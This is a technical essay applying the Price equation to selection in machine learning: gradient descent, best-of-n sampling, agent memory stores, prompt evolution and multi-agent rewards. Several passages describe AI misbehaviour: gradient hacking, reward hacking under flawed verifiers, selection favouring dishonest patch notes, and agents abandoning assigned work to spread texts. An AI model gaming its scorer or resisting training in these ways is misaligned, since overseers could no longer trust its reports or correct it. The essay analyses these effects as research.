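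Learning can affect selection even when its results aren't inherited, because fitness depends on performance after learning. In Hinton and Nowlan's search for a 20-bit target, suppose each individual makes 100 attempts, flipping each inherited bit with a probability of 0.1 on each attempt. An individual that starts one bit from the target has a 74% chance of finding it, compared with 14% from two bits away and 1.7% from three. Fitness therefore rises as the inherited bits get closer to the target, whereas without learning only an exact match would raise it.

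Gradient methods can use the same arrangement. Model-agnostic meta-learning searches for initial weights that need only a few training steps to work well on a new task. Its inner loop trains on a task, and its outer loop discards the trained weights and adjusts the initial ones along the gradient of performance after training. The look-ahead optimizer instead keeps part of the inner loop's result by moving its stored weights partway toward the trained ones.

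An example with one weight shows the difference. The weight starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target of 6. Each inner step covers half the remaining distance, so three steps reach 5.25. A look-ahead optimizer that moves halfway to that point starts the next round from 2.625. In meta-learning, the inner loop has removed seven-eighths of the starting distance, which reduces the slope of the final loss with respect to the starting point to 1/64 of its original value. With an outer learning rate of 1, the next round starts from 0.094.

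Learning therefore weakened the selection pressure on the starting point here, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's example it created that pressure. Learning could also weaken selection on agents' initial prompts. If tracers quickly relearn careful checking on every job, an outer loop that copies only their initial prompts will barely favor careful prompts over careless ones.

Frank compares the look-ahead optimizer's outer step to selection and transmission between groups. With only one inner run, there is no covariance between groups, so the step is better described as transmission alone. A between-group term requires several inner runs that leave different numbers of successors, as in population-based training.

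### Whether gradient descent counts as selection

The best argument for treating gradient descent as selection is that mutation and selection can follow a gradient without anyone calculating it. Let a parent with weights $\theta$ produce an offspring with weights $\theta + \varepsilon$, where the mutation $\varepsilon$ is tiny and equally likely in every direction. The offspring replaces its parent with probability $\tfrac12 + c\,[f(\theta+\varepsilon) - f(\theta)]$, where $f$ is a fixed fitness score and $c$ a constant. For a tiny mutation, the difference in brackets is $\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f$. The $\tfrac12$ contributes nothing to the expected step, because opposite mutations cancel. What remains is

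$$E\big[\varepsilon\,c\,(\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f)\big] = c\,\sigma^2\,\nabla f ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutation in each direction. On average, the lineage takes a gradient step.

*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows something similar for a common algorithm in which a parent competes with several mutants and the best survives. When mutations are small, the algorithm follows clipped gradient descent, which limits step size, plus noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

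The argument requires a fixed number of weights, each of which varies continuously. It also requires that mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, that fitness does not change as the population changes, and that no individual combines the genes of two parents. Biological evolution violates most of these conditions, and so do agents that learn from each other's transcripts or whose payoffs depend on their teammates.

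Even under these conditions, only the average step matches. The noise in ordinary training comes from sampling the data. If every training example pushes two weights in the same direction, the noise moves them together, while independent mutations would not.

Whether selection favors a mutation also depends on the mutation's size. Suppose a network contains two copies of a module, with settings $x$ and $y$, and its performance is $(x+y)/2 - 100(x-y)^2$, where the second term penalizes any mismatch. Starting from equal settings, a mutation that raises $x$ alone by 0.1 gains 0.05 from the first term and loses 1 from the second, so selection rejects it. A mutation of only 0.001 gains 0.0005 and loses 0.0001, so selection favors it. A gradient step raises both settings equally, so it creates no mismatch. Duplication therefore keeps large mutations from changing the module, but not tiny mutations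 or gradient descent.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection and considers the objection that its variation isn't random, since the gradient biases it. The paper replies that such cases still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, although it wouldn't call them natural selection. But if the weights are the units, gradient descent doesn't satisfy those conditions, because it calculates what small changes would do and then makes one, without producing variants.

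Gradient learning is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection in one respect, because developers choose both the training environment and the trait that earns reward. Soubki and colleagues compare hitchhiking traits to Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness from 1959 but which also developed spotted coats and floppy ears. However, a breeder has to wait for useful variation and then accept or reject whole animals, while a gradient step adjusts every weight in response to every example. This makes a gradient step more like an animal learning during its lifetime, which falls under transmission in the Price equation when the animal is the unit.

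It would be reasonable to call changes in the probabilities of answers "selection", since their shares and fitnesses are well defined, and to call changes in an agent's weights "transmission". The choice of word determines which of the equation's terms a developer will look at, but doesn't change what training does to the model.

### Competition inside one network

A harder question is whether parts of a single network can compete, and whether one can gain at the expense of the whole. Plain gradient descent changes each part's weights along the slope of the same loss. If the parts are $1, \dots, n$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, a small step changes the loss $L$ by about

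$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_i L \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\nabla_i L$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of part $i$. No term in the sum can be negative, so each part's own change reduces the shared loss or leaves it alone. No part can grow by making that loss worse, at least while steps are small.

Parts of a network can still compete to be useful. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "kinetic competition" between two circuits in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One circuit memorizes and the other generalizes, and a gate controls how much each contributes to the prediction. Training moves the gate toward whichever circuit currently gives the correct continuation a higher probability. Most networks ended up with one circuit or the other.

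A gate of this sort fits the Price equation well because the two circuits' contributions are shares that add up to 1. If each circuit contributes half, and they assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct continuation, the combined probability is 0.6. If each circuit's fitness were its own probability divided by the combined one, the better circuit's share would rise from 0.5 to 0.667. A gradient step on the gate also raises that share, because doing so improves the whole network's prediction. The size of the increase depends on the learning rate.

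Developers can also build competition into a network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) adds terms to the loss that make modules compete for use and for neurons. The modules specialized in different groups of data while the network kept its accuracy, although the experiments covered at most three layers. *Selection processes for subagents* offers admittedly rough ideas about how several agent-like modules might arise without such design. For instance, a network that receives the information it needs to choose between fighting and fleeing only at the last moment might prepare both plans in parallel. Even then, the modules would be specialists under a common loss and need not compete.

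A part that did benefit by harming the network would resemble a gene with meiotic drive, which gets into more than half of its carrier's eggs or sperm even if the carrier suffers. This is one way to picture gradient hacking, a hypothetical strategy in which a network, or a part of one, behaves so that training preserves it. The comparison fails because a driving gene takes places in eggs or sperm from its rival, while gradient descent has no such places to compete for and separately corrects every weight that contributes to a harmful behavior.

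Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* makes the last point and identifies two exceptions. A circuit could survive if something shielded it from the gradient. Weaker optimizers, such as genetic algorithms, would also make survival easier. They find a direction that lowers the loss but not the steepest one, which allows "trade" between parts of a network. An agent team's prompts, if they evolve by trial and error, are therefore less protected against selfish parts than its weights are under gradient descent.

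Reinforcement learning is also limited to crediting behavior that occurs. If a model gives a better answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time. A part of the model that keeps it from trying an alternative can last a long time even if the gradient does nothing to preserve that part, because training seldom produces evidence against it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applies selection inside a single network in its behavioral selection model. In this model, an AI's behavior comes from patterns of computation that gain or lose influence during training according to the behavior they cause. One pattern might make the tracer check reports to get them right, and another might make it check them to earn points. If both lead to the same checked reports, they earn the same reward, so which one gains more influence depends on how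 the network started and how easily training can strengthen each.

This can help predict motives, but it isn't yet a Price calculation, which would need a measure of each pattern's share of influence. Most networks have no gate from which to read that share. Two analysts could also divide the same network into different patterns and get different covariances. Separate agents are easier to count, but if they also have separate weights and rewards, each follows the gradient of its own reward, and its changes are no longer guaranteed to reduce a common loss.

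## Selection at inference time among answers, prompts and memories

At inference time, selection acts only on text (sampled answers, prompts and memory entries). For best-of-n sampling, the Price equation gives the whole effect of choosing an answer in one line.

The chosen answer leaves one copy and the others leave none. Mean fitness is therefore $1/n$, and the winner's fitness relative to that mean is $n$. If the answers have trait values $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with average $\bar z$, then

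$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{1}{n}\,n\,z_{\text{win}} - \bar z = z_{\text{win}} - \bar z .$$

The covariance is simply the winner's trait minus the average trait.

Predicting this difference before sampling requires an assumption about how scores relate to the trait. Suppose that the two are jointly normal, so that both follow bell curves and the average trait at each score lies on a straight line. For an answer whose score is $s$ standard deviations above the mean,

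$$E(z \mid s) = \mu_z + \rho\,\sigma_z\, s ,$$

where $\mu_z$ and $\sigma_z$ are the trait's mean and standard deviation and $\rho$ is its correlation with the score. The choice depends only on the score, and the winner's expected $s$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, $m_n$. The expected shift is therefore

$$E(z_{\text{win}}) - \mu_z = \rho\,\sigma_z\, m_n ,$$

with $m_n$ equal to 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

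For example, let the trait be the honesty of the note that the patch writer attaches to each patch. Suppose the scorer gives higher marks to confident notes, so that score and honesty correlate at −0.3. With 16 drafts, honesty is expected to fall by 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations. If honesty ratings average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, the notes that reach the board average 64.7. With 64 drafts, the fall is 0.70 standard deviations, so quadrupling the number of drafts makes the fall about a third larger.

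The correlation has to be calculated from answers to the same prompt, because only those compete with each other. Honest notes may well score higher across different jobs, for instance because easy repairs produce notes that are both honest and confident.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that doesn't assume normal distributions. Suppose the highest-scoring of $n$ answers is selected. If an answer scores higher than a fraction $u$ of all the answers the model might give, its expected fitness is $n u^{n-1}$, which is $n$ times its chance of beating the other $n-1$. The expected gain in true quality $R$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(n u^{n-1}, R)$. With two answers, fitness rises in proportion to rank, so the whole range of answers matters. With 64, about 47% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. A scorer that ranks most answers correctly can therefore choose badly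 if it misranks those near the top.

### When more search lowers quality

In the normal model, more search always helps if the scorer correlates positively with quality. With real scorers, more search can reduce quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, to choose among them. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard).

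The table gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

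Their remedy is a penalty they call caution. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. Its errors are larger on unusual answers, where the reward model is also less reliable, so the selection rule subtracts the error from the reward model's score. The researchers trained this network only on GSM8K, but it also helped on the other two benchmarks. On those two, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that the reward model's ranking made selection worse there.

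Over-optimization occurs when very high scores come more from errors in scoring than from quality. Gui and colleagues treat a score as true quality plus an independent error. If large errors are as rare as in a bell curve, more search keeps helping. If they are much more common, a very high score is weak evidence of quality, and with enough search the expected quality of the top-scoring answer falls back to that of a randomly chosen one.

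Bell curves are no protection, however, if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one:

$$n^* \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those of wrong ones. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, accuracy starts to fall at about 23 answers. If it is 1.2, accuracy starts to fall at about 270,000. When Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model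 pairs, correct answers had the higher average, but wrong answers often had the larger spread.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as search grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui and colleagues' measurements suggest that the harmful courses are uncommon with moderate search. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. The answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on one benchmark of short Python programs. One of these reward models did best with two answers and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others did harm from the start and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Tests with 32 answers can't detect a fall that begins at 100, so these results don't contradict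 those from 512 answers.

Similar results appear in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with flawed verifiers choosing among candidate actions. In one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. That group was selected because it showed the problem clearly. Over all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The gap was larger for safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

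Another remedy is to search less. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a limit on the number of answers and the other half to test it. On the six bad combinations, the limit scored 9.2 points higher than always choosing among 32 answers. This method requires questions with known answers. Yano and colleagues avoid that by fitting two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, treating the higher one as correct answers, and stopping at the estimated turning point. Their method improved accuracy and saved computation on problems where search backfired, but didn't raise accuracy on the others. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) addresses choice by an imperfect reward model by keeping the selected answers close to the language model's usual ones. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it also blocks unusual answers that are better.

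### When the effects of selection accumulate

Best-of-n sampling alone has no inheritance, so the fall in the honesty example is 0.53 standard deviations on both the first job and the hundredth.

Fine-tuning on the winners changes this. Suppose the developer trains the patch writer until its ordinary answers have the same distribution as its old winners. Each new answer is then equivalent to the best of 16 original answers, so the best of 16 new answers is equivalent to the best of 256 original ones. Honesty is now 0.85 standard deviations below its original level, and a third round of selection puts it 1.09 below. The steps shrink because each round reduces the variation in scores. New kinds of jobs or imperfect imitation could restore that variation, and honesty would then fall faster.

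Soubki and colleagues show similar accumulation under reinforcement learning in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality. A second trait earned no reward, but over 2,000 updates it spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. In their experiment with a language model's internal signals, most of the change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterward. The direction of selection on a trait is thus easier to predict than how long that selection lasts.

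Selection can accumulate in stored text without any change to the weights. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a wrong record in memory can distort a later run, which the system then stores as another example. In tests with AgentDriver, a driving agent, every rule for adding records did worse than an error-free version of the same rule, and the gap appeared immediately.

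*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, in which a memory entry affects an agent's behavior, from error reproduction, in which that influence ends up in a new entry. The distinction matters for counting fitness because an entry that misleads ten agents but never shapes another entry has a large effect but no stored descendants.

Some systems explicitly breed new items from stored ones. *SkillForge* (2026) keeps a library of skills, each with a fitness score. It picks skills with moderate scores as parents, has a language model write an altered version of each, and adds the new version on trial. When the library exceeds its size limit, the system deletes the established skills with the lowest scores.

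A skill's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 minus this score, so a skill with a score of 0.3 is 1.75 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.6. The system favors weak skills in order to repair them, so they have more offspring, although strong skills survive longer. The score therefore isn't fitness in the Price equation's sense, and an analyst should measure fitness by counting surviving skills and their offspring.

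### EvoChamber

*EVOCHAMBER* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes its agents, teams and population while it runs. It starts with 20 identical agents that all use one model, and it never updates the model's weights. It assembles a team of three agents for each task.

At the agent level, each member writes two lessons after a task, one for that type of task and one for general use, and retrieves similar lessons later. The system also keeps an estimate $q$ of each agent's competence on each type of task. The estimate starts at 0.5, and after a task with reward $r$ it becomes $0.7q + 0.3r$, so one full success raises it from 0.5 to 0.65. All three members receive the team's reward, regardless of how much each contributed.

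At the team level, the agent with the highest competence on the task type leads. A second member, the complement, is chosen for its competence, its past results with the leader, and skills that differ from the leader's. The third, the scout, has little experience with that type of task and different skills from the other two. The leader then uses a shared record of earlier choices to decide whether the team votes, debates, splits the task or has one agent criticize another's work.

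If the system always chose the three best agents, only those three would gain experience, and the pool would lose its diversity. In the Price equation, selection requires variance. The scout's place maintains that variance but somewhat reduces performance on the current task.

At the population level, a process called CoDream starts when a team fails or its members disagree. The members review their own attempts, compare failures with successes, propose strategies and criticize one another's proposals. The system turns the surviving proposals into short insights and writes each one into the memories of agents whose competence on that task type is below the median. Every ten tasks, it also edits the pool:

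- It can clone agents in the top 10% by recent average reward. A clone gets a full copy of its parent's memory and an altered role description.
- It merges agents whose skills are nearly identical.
- It deletes agents, with their memories, after at least ten consecutive tasks below 80% of the pool's average.
- It adds new agents with empty memories for task types that nobody covers.

With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, EvoChamber solved 63.9% of a stream of hard mathematics problems. A single agent solved 29.8%, and the best competing method, which shares memories equally among all agents, solved 48.4%. EvoChamber reached 75.7% on programming tasks, compared with 70.8% for a vote among five answers, and 87.1% on a stream of six kinds of task, compared with 84.0% for the best alternative. The advantage was smaller with a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, which improved from 67.5% to 79.6% in mathematics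 and from 86.9% to 88.8% on the mixed stream.

Zhang and colleagues then switched off parts of the system on the mixed stream. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points when teams were chosen at random, by 3.0 when every team had to vote, and by 10.8 when CoDream was removed. Without the operations that clone, merge, delete and add agents, accuracy was only 0.1 points lower in the first third of the stream and 0.8 lower in the last. In a separate test on 30 mathematics tasks, the pool without CoDream scored 63.3%, no better than a single agent. The full system scored 70%, a difference of only two tasks.

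These differences in accuracy are not terms of the Price equation, but if agents are the units, they suggest that transmission helped this system much more than selection did. CoDream changes agents' memories and therefore belongs to transmission, while cloning and deletion produce selection. If insights are the units, CoDream is a copying process, and an analyst can study selection among insights directly.

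The shared reward also limits selection within teams. The three members of a team earn the same reward on each task, so an agent can't improve its rank by outdoing its teammates. Agents' average rewards differ because they served on different teams, though an agent may also rank highly because it received easier tasks.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who copy successful assistants after each assistant has played four games with changing teammates, in groups of 4 or 64. With so few games, an agent's results still depend partly on luck in its teammates, and the paper identifies this variation as the signal for multilevel selection. More games would average out the variation, but if teams form at random and payoffs are additive, this reduces the noise in an agent's fitness without changing the expected covariance between fitness and the trait.

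In EvoChamber, a few agents can produce most of the insights. Its logs for the mathematics stream record 34 runs of CoDream, which produced 93 insights. Three agents supplied 72 of them (77%) and accounted for all 43 occasions on which the system pushed an agent toward further specialization. Runs in a different task order also produced specialists, but different agents took those roles, so early luck probably decided which agents specialized.

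The insights also varied in quality. Those from ordinary competition problems described useful techniques, such as ways of counting without duplicates, but those from harder problems that nobody on the team had solved were general advice about reading the question carefully. This advice still passed the system's check because a second attempt using it scored slightly higher than the first. The distribution rule can send a weak insight to as many agents as a good one, so selection among insights depends mainly on the check and on which ones agents later retrieve.

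### Prompts and ideas that spread

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolates selection among prompts, which EvoChamber combines with many other processes. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors replaced its prompt. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rules.

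Every agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the other market, errors cost nothing, but every token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. An agent that used the initial average of about 310 tokens per answer went bankrupt in its fifth round. Average output fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell to 10%, although payment did not depend on accuracy.

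Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated less. Across all agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. Prompt changes alone did not explain the fall. In a control without payments, where the system replaced two randomly chosen agents per round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant with ten runs. If it reflects a real bias in how the model rewrites prompts, the transmission term was positive, and selection for short answers had to outweigh it.

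After 25 rounds, an average of 1.3 of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants in the token market, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the control. Because lineages also died out in the control, the loss of lineages alone can't establish selection.

This experiment had one level because the agents did not work in teams. But if the 20 agents had belonged to one company whose customers paid for correct answers, the charge for tokens would have been an inner loop that worked against the company.

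Text can also spread because its readers pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to transmit them, both in a six-agent programming team and along chains of agents that met in pairs. Agents in the chains lost their context between meetings, so an idea survived only if an agent saved it to a file. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability $p$, the idea tends to spread when an agent meets more than $1/p$ others, which is more than five when $p = 0.2$.

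In some chains, the original message faded as agents restated it, so the trait "contains the original message" declined through transmission, but the rate at which agents passed the text on did not fall. In the programming team, some agents abandoned their assigned work for the new cause, which spread the text but reduced the team's output. The researchers had evolved the texts for their ability to spread, so the experiments show that texts can spread this way but not how often they would do so on their own. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, newer and more capable models tended to resist them, and a brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all spread.

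### Calculating the within-system term for memory entries

The same accounting works for ordinary memories. In this invented example, two repair teams each have a store of ten entries. Shortcut entries, which advise agents to skip a check, have trait value 1, and the others have 0. Agents find the shortcuts quick to follow and often save new versions of them, so after a month each shortcut has left two copies in its store and each other entry has left one, counting the original if it is still there.

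Team B repairs more software than team A, so at the end of the month the developer installs team B's store in three teams and team A's in one.

| | Team A's store | Team B's store | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and other entries at the start | 4 and 6 | 1 and 9 | 5 and 15 |
| Copies per shortcut | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Copies per other entry | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Shortcuts and other entries at the end | 8 and 6 | 6 and 27 | 14 and 33 |
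| Mean fitness | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.35 |
| Share of shortcuts before | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Share of shortcuts after | 0.571 | 0.182 | 0.298 |

For each store, the within-system covariance is the average of fitness times trait, minus mean fitness times the share of shortcuts. Team A's is $0.4 \times 2 - 1.4 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and team B's is $0.1 \times 6 - 3.3 \times 0.1 = 0.27$. Their average, 0.255, is the within-system term. The between-system term is −0.1425, because the store with more shortcuts got fewer installations. Together they give

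$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{0.255 - 0.1425}{2.35} = 0.048 ,$$

which matches the rise from 0.25 to 0.298. Shortcuts became more common even though the developer favored the team with fewer of them. Installing team B's store three times also tripled its contribution to the within-system term, because the developer copied the shortcuts that had spread inside it.

If the developer had discarded team A's store, the share of shortcuts would have fallen to 0.182. But every entry in that store would have had a fitness of zero, so the covariance within the store would also have been zero, and the calculation would have left out how shortcuts spread there during the month. Logging the number of copies just before the developer's decision keeps that information.

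Real logs need some interpretation before they yield such numbers. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) provides a method for recording what agents receive from memory. Some systems insert the same entry before every model call, so a job with 100 calls could seem to produce 100 copies. The method groups identical deliveries while an earlier copy is still visible to the agent. It also compares the entry with what the agent already knew, because an action that matches a memory may have had another cause. An AI judge then follows the agent's later actions and cites the steps that support its verdict.

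They applied this to 8,000 attempts at real software repairs, using three memory systems in four configurations. Success rates were within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory. Most delivered entries were irrelevant, and agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. The number of times an entry is delivered is therefore a poor measure of its influence. It can still be the right measure of fitness if the population consists of loaded texts. For a store that persists over many jobs, an analyst should instead count stored descendants, as in the example.

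Counting an entry's descendants shows whether it spreads, but not whether it harms the system. A harmful entry is spreading if it leaves more copies than the average entry in its store, even though the system performs worse with it than without it. Success rates alone are not enough to identify such entries. In Xu and colleagues' data, 23.2% of attempts in which memory helped still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which it did harm still succeeded. Those 16 are only 0.2% of all attempts, so there is little evidence so far that harmful entries commonly spread through working memory systems.

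A memory store's scoring rule could help harmful entries spread. *AdMem* (2026) describes a memory system that raises an entry's score after a success, lowers it after a failure, and eventually deletes entries with low scores. The paper acknowledges that the system updates the score of every retrieved entry, even if the agent didn't use it. An ignored entry therefore gets credit for a success, and a broken tool lowers the score of every entry retrieved for that action. A harmful entry could keep a good score if the system usually retrieves it together with helpful ones.

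The most direct test is to withhold a suspect entry from randomly chosen jobs. If a team completes 62% of its repairs with the entry and 70% without it, then with 200 jobs in each group the 8-point difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. With 800 jobs in each group it is about 3.4 times, which is convincing. Xu and colleagues mention other methods that delete entries and repeat the task, or compare results across many subsets of the memory. All of these need extra runs, so it makes sense to start with the entries that leave the most copies.

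## Training agents on individual or shared rewards

Developers can train each agent in a team on its own score or on the team's. The two-level Price equation shows which part of the learning signal each choice keeps.

### The policy gradient between and within runs

A run is one complete attempt at a task by the whole team. Let each run $s$ be a group whose members are the actions of its agents. Agent $j$ receives the reward $R_{sj}$, and $g_{sj}$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make its action more likely. $R_s$ and $g_s$ are the averages of these over the run. If all agents use the same weights and all runs have equally many agents, the policy gradient per agent is the covariance of $R$ and $g$, which splits like any other covariance:

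$$E(R\,g) = \mathrm{Cov}_s(R_s, g_s) + E_s\big[\mathrm{Cov}_j(R_{sj}, g_{sj})\big].$$

This split is a new, unpublished derivation, but it only combines the policy gradient with the two-level Price equation. Its first term compares whole runs, and its second compares teammates within a run. If every agent in a run receives the same reward $R_s$, rewards don't vary within the run and only the first term remains. If the developer instead subtracts each run's average reward from its agents' rewards, every run averages zero and only the second term remains.

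The payoffs of the sharers and hoarders can serve as rewards, so an agent earns $1 + 2p - 0.5z$ points. Suppose a single weight controls sharing through a logistic function, and each agent currently shares with probability 0.5. Then $g$ is 0.5 for an agent that shares and −0.5 for one that hoards. In a batch of two runs with ten agents each, eight agents happen to share in the first run and two in the second.

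| Reward for each agent | Between runs | Within runs | Update in this batch | Average update over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 0.135 | −0.08 | 0.055 | −0.075 |
| The run's average | 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.0375 |
| Its own points minus the run's average | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.1125 |

With a learning rate of 1, these batch updates would move the probability of sharing from 50% to 51.4%, 53.4% and 48.0%.

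The last column differs because a split of eight and two is unusual when ten agents choose independently. With independent choices, the variance between runs averages 0.025, compared with 0.09 in this batch. Individual rewards discourage sharing in the long run because an agent that shares gains 0.2 points from its own post but loses 0.5. The shared reward encourages sharing because each sharer raises the team's average by 0.15.

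A run's own average, unlike a fixed number, depends on what the agents in that run did, so subtracting it removes the reward for making the whole team better. A developer could make this mistake by grading teammates on a curve, or by standardizing rewards within each run to reduce noise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual method for language models, avoids it. As *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes GRPO for teams, the system attempts the same task several times, and each agent's training signal is its run's reward minus the mean over all the runs, divided by the standard deviation across runs. In the example, the averages of 2.2 and 1.3 become +1 and −1, which rescales the update to 0.3 but keeps its direction.

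A shared reward also excludes transfers between teammates. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) simulates flocking agents that graze and exchange resources. Because one agent's gain in an exchange is another's loss, the paper leaves exchanges out of a group's fitness, which is the amount its members graze minus the energy they use.

Agents get credit in the between-run term only for differences that their own choices produced. Suppose the lead agent had told the first team to share and the second not to bother, raising the chance of sharing to 80% in the first run and lowering it to 20% in the second. The eight and two sharers would then match the expected numbers, so $g$ would average zero in both runs and the between-run term for the specialists' choices would disappear. Individual rewards would still push the specialists away from sharing,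 by −0.08. A shared reward would credit the lead agent's instructions for the difference.

Developers can mix the two kinds of reward by making a fraction $\lambda$ of each agent's reward the run's average and the rest its own points. The between-run term stays the same, and the within-run term is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Over many runs with ten agents, the update is $0.0375 - 0.1125\,(1-\lambda)$, so sharing becomes more common only if $\lambda$ is above two-thirds. In teams of 100, the threshold is about 97%, because one agent's choice moves the average a tenth as much but the agent still loses half a point by sharing. Mixtures are common in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) tagged 15 of the 84 entries in a curated pool as combining several kinds of reward, 10 as using shared rewards and 4 as using individual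 ones.

### Factoredness and learnability

Engineers studied this choice long before teams of language models existed. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) considers large collections of learning programs, each trying to maximize its own reward. A separate score, called the world utility, rates the behavior of the whole collection. The designer can't control the programs directly but can choose their rewards.

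Wolpert and Tumer want these rewards to be factored and learnable. A reward is factored if, with the teammates' actions held fixed, it ranks an agent's possible actions in the same order as the team's score does, so an agent that improves its own reward also improves the team's score. A reward is learnable if it depends mostly on the agent's own action and little on what teammates do. They call the teammates' influence on a reward its opacity. In general, no set of rewards can be factored and have zero opacity for every agent.

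In the sharing example, an agent's own points are not factored, because sharing lowers them by 0.3 but raises the team's average by 0.15. A shared reward is always factored, since it is the team's score, but it gets harder to learn from as the team grows. In a team of ten, an agent's choice to share changes the average by 0.15, while the choices of the other nine agents make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.225. An agent with its own weights would need about 36 runs before the estimated benefit of sharing was two standard errors above zero. In a team of 100, it would need about 400.

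Wolpert and Tumer compare a shared reward to stock options. Options give every employee a reason to want the company to do well, but in a large company hardly anyone can see how their own work affects the share price. This may be why options tend to work better in small companies.

Their solution is to subtract from the team's score something that the agent can't influence. This leaves the ranking of its actions alone, so the reward stays factored, and a good choice of what to subtract removes much of the noise. Write $G$ for the team's score, $a_j$ for agent $j$'s action and $a_{-j}$ for the actions of its teammates. The aristocrat utility subtracts the score that the team would get on average if agent $j$ chose again while its teammates' actions stayed fixed:

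$$G(a_j, a_{-j}) - E_{a_j'}\big[G(a_j', a_{-j})\big].$$

The wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film, replaces the agent's action with a fixed one. If the fixed action is to do nothing, the utility measures what the team would lose without the agent. It is usually noisier than the aristocrat utility but easier to use. The aristocrat utility is harder to use because it depends on how likely the agent is to choose each action, and those probabilities shift as soon as the agent starts to learn from it.

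Such rewards are called counterfactual credit because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the sharing example, the aristocrat utility is +0.075 for every sharer and −0.075 for every hoarder, whatever their teammates do. The update is therefore 0.0375 in every batch, while the shared reward produces that update only on average. For example, if both runs in a batch have five sharers, they score the same, and agents with a shared reward learn nothing from them.

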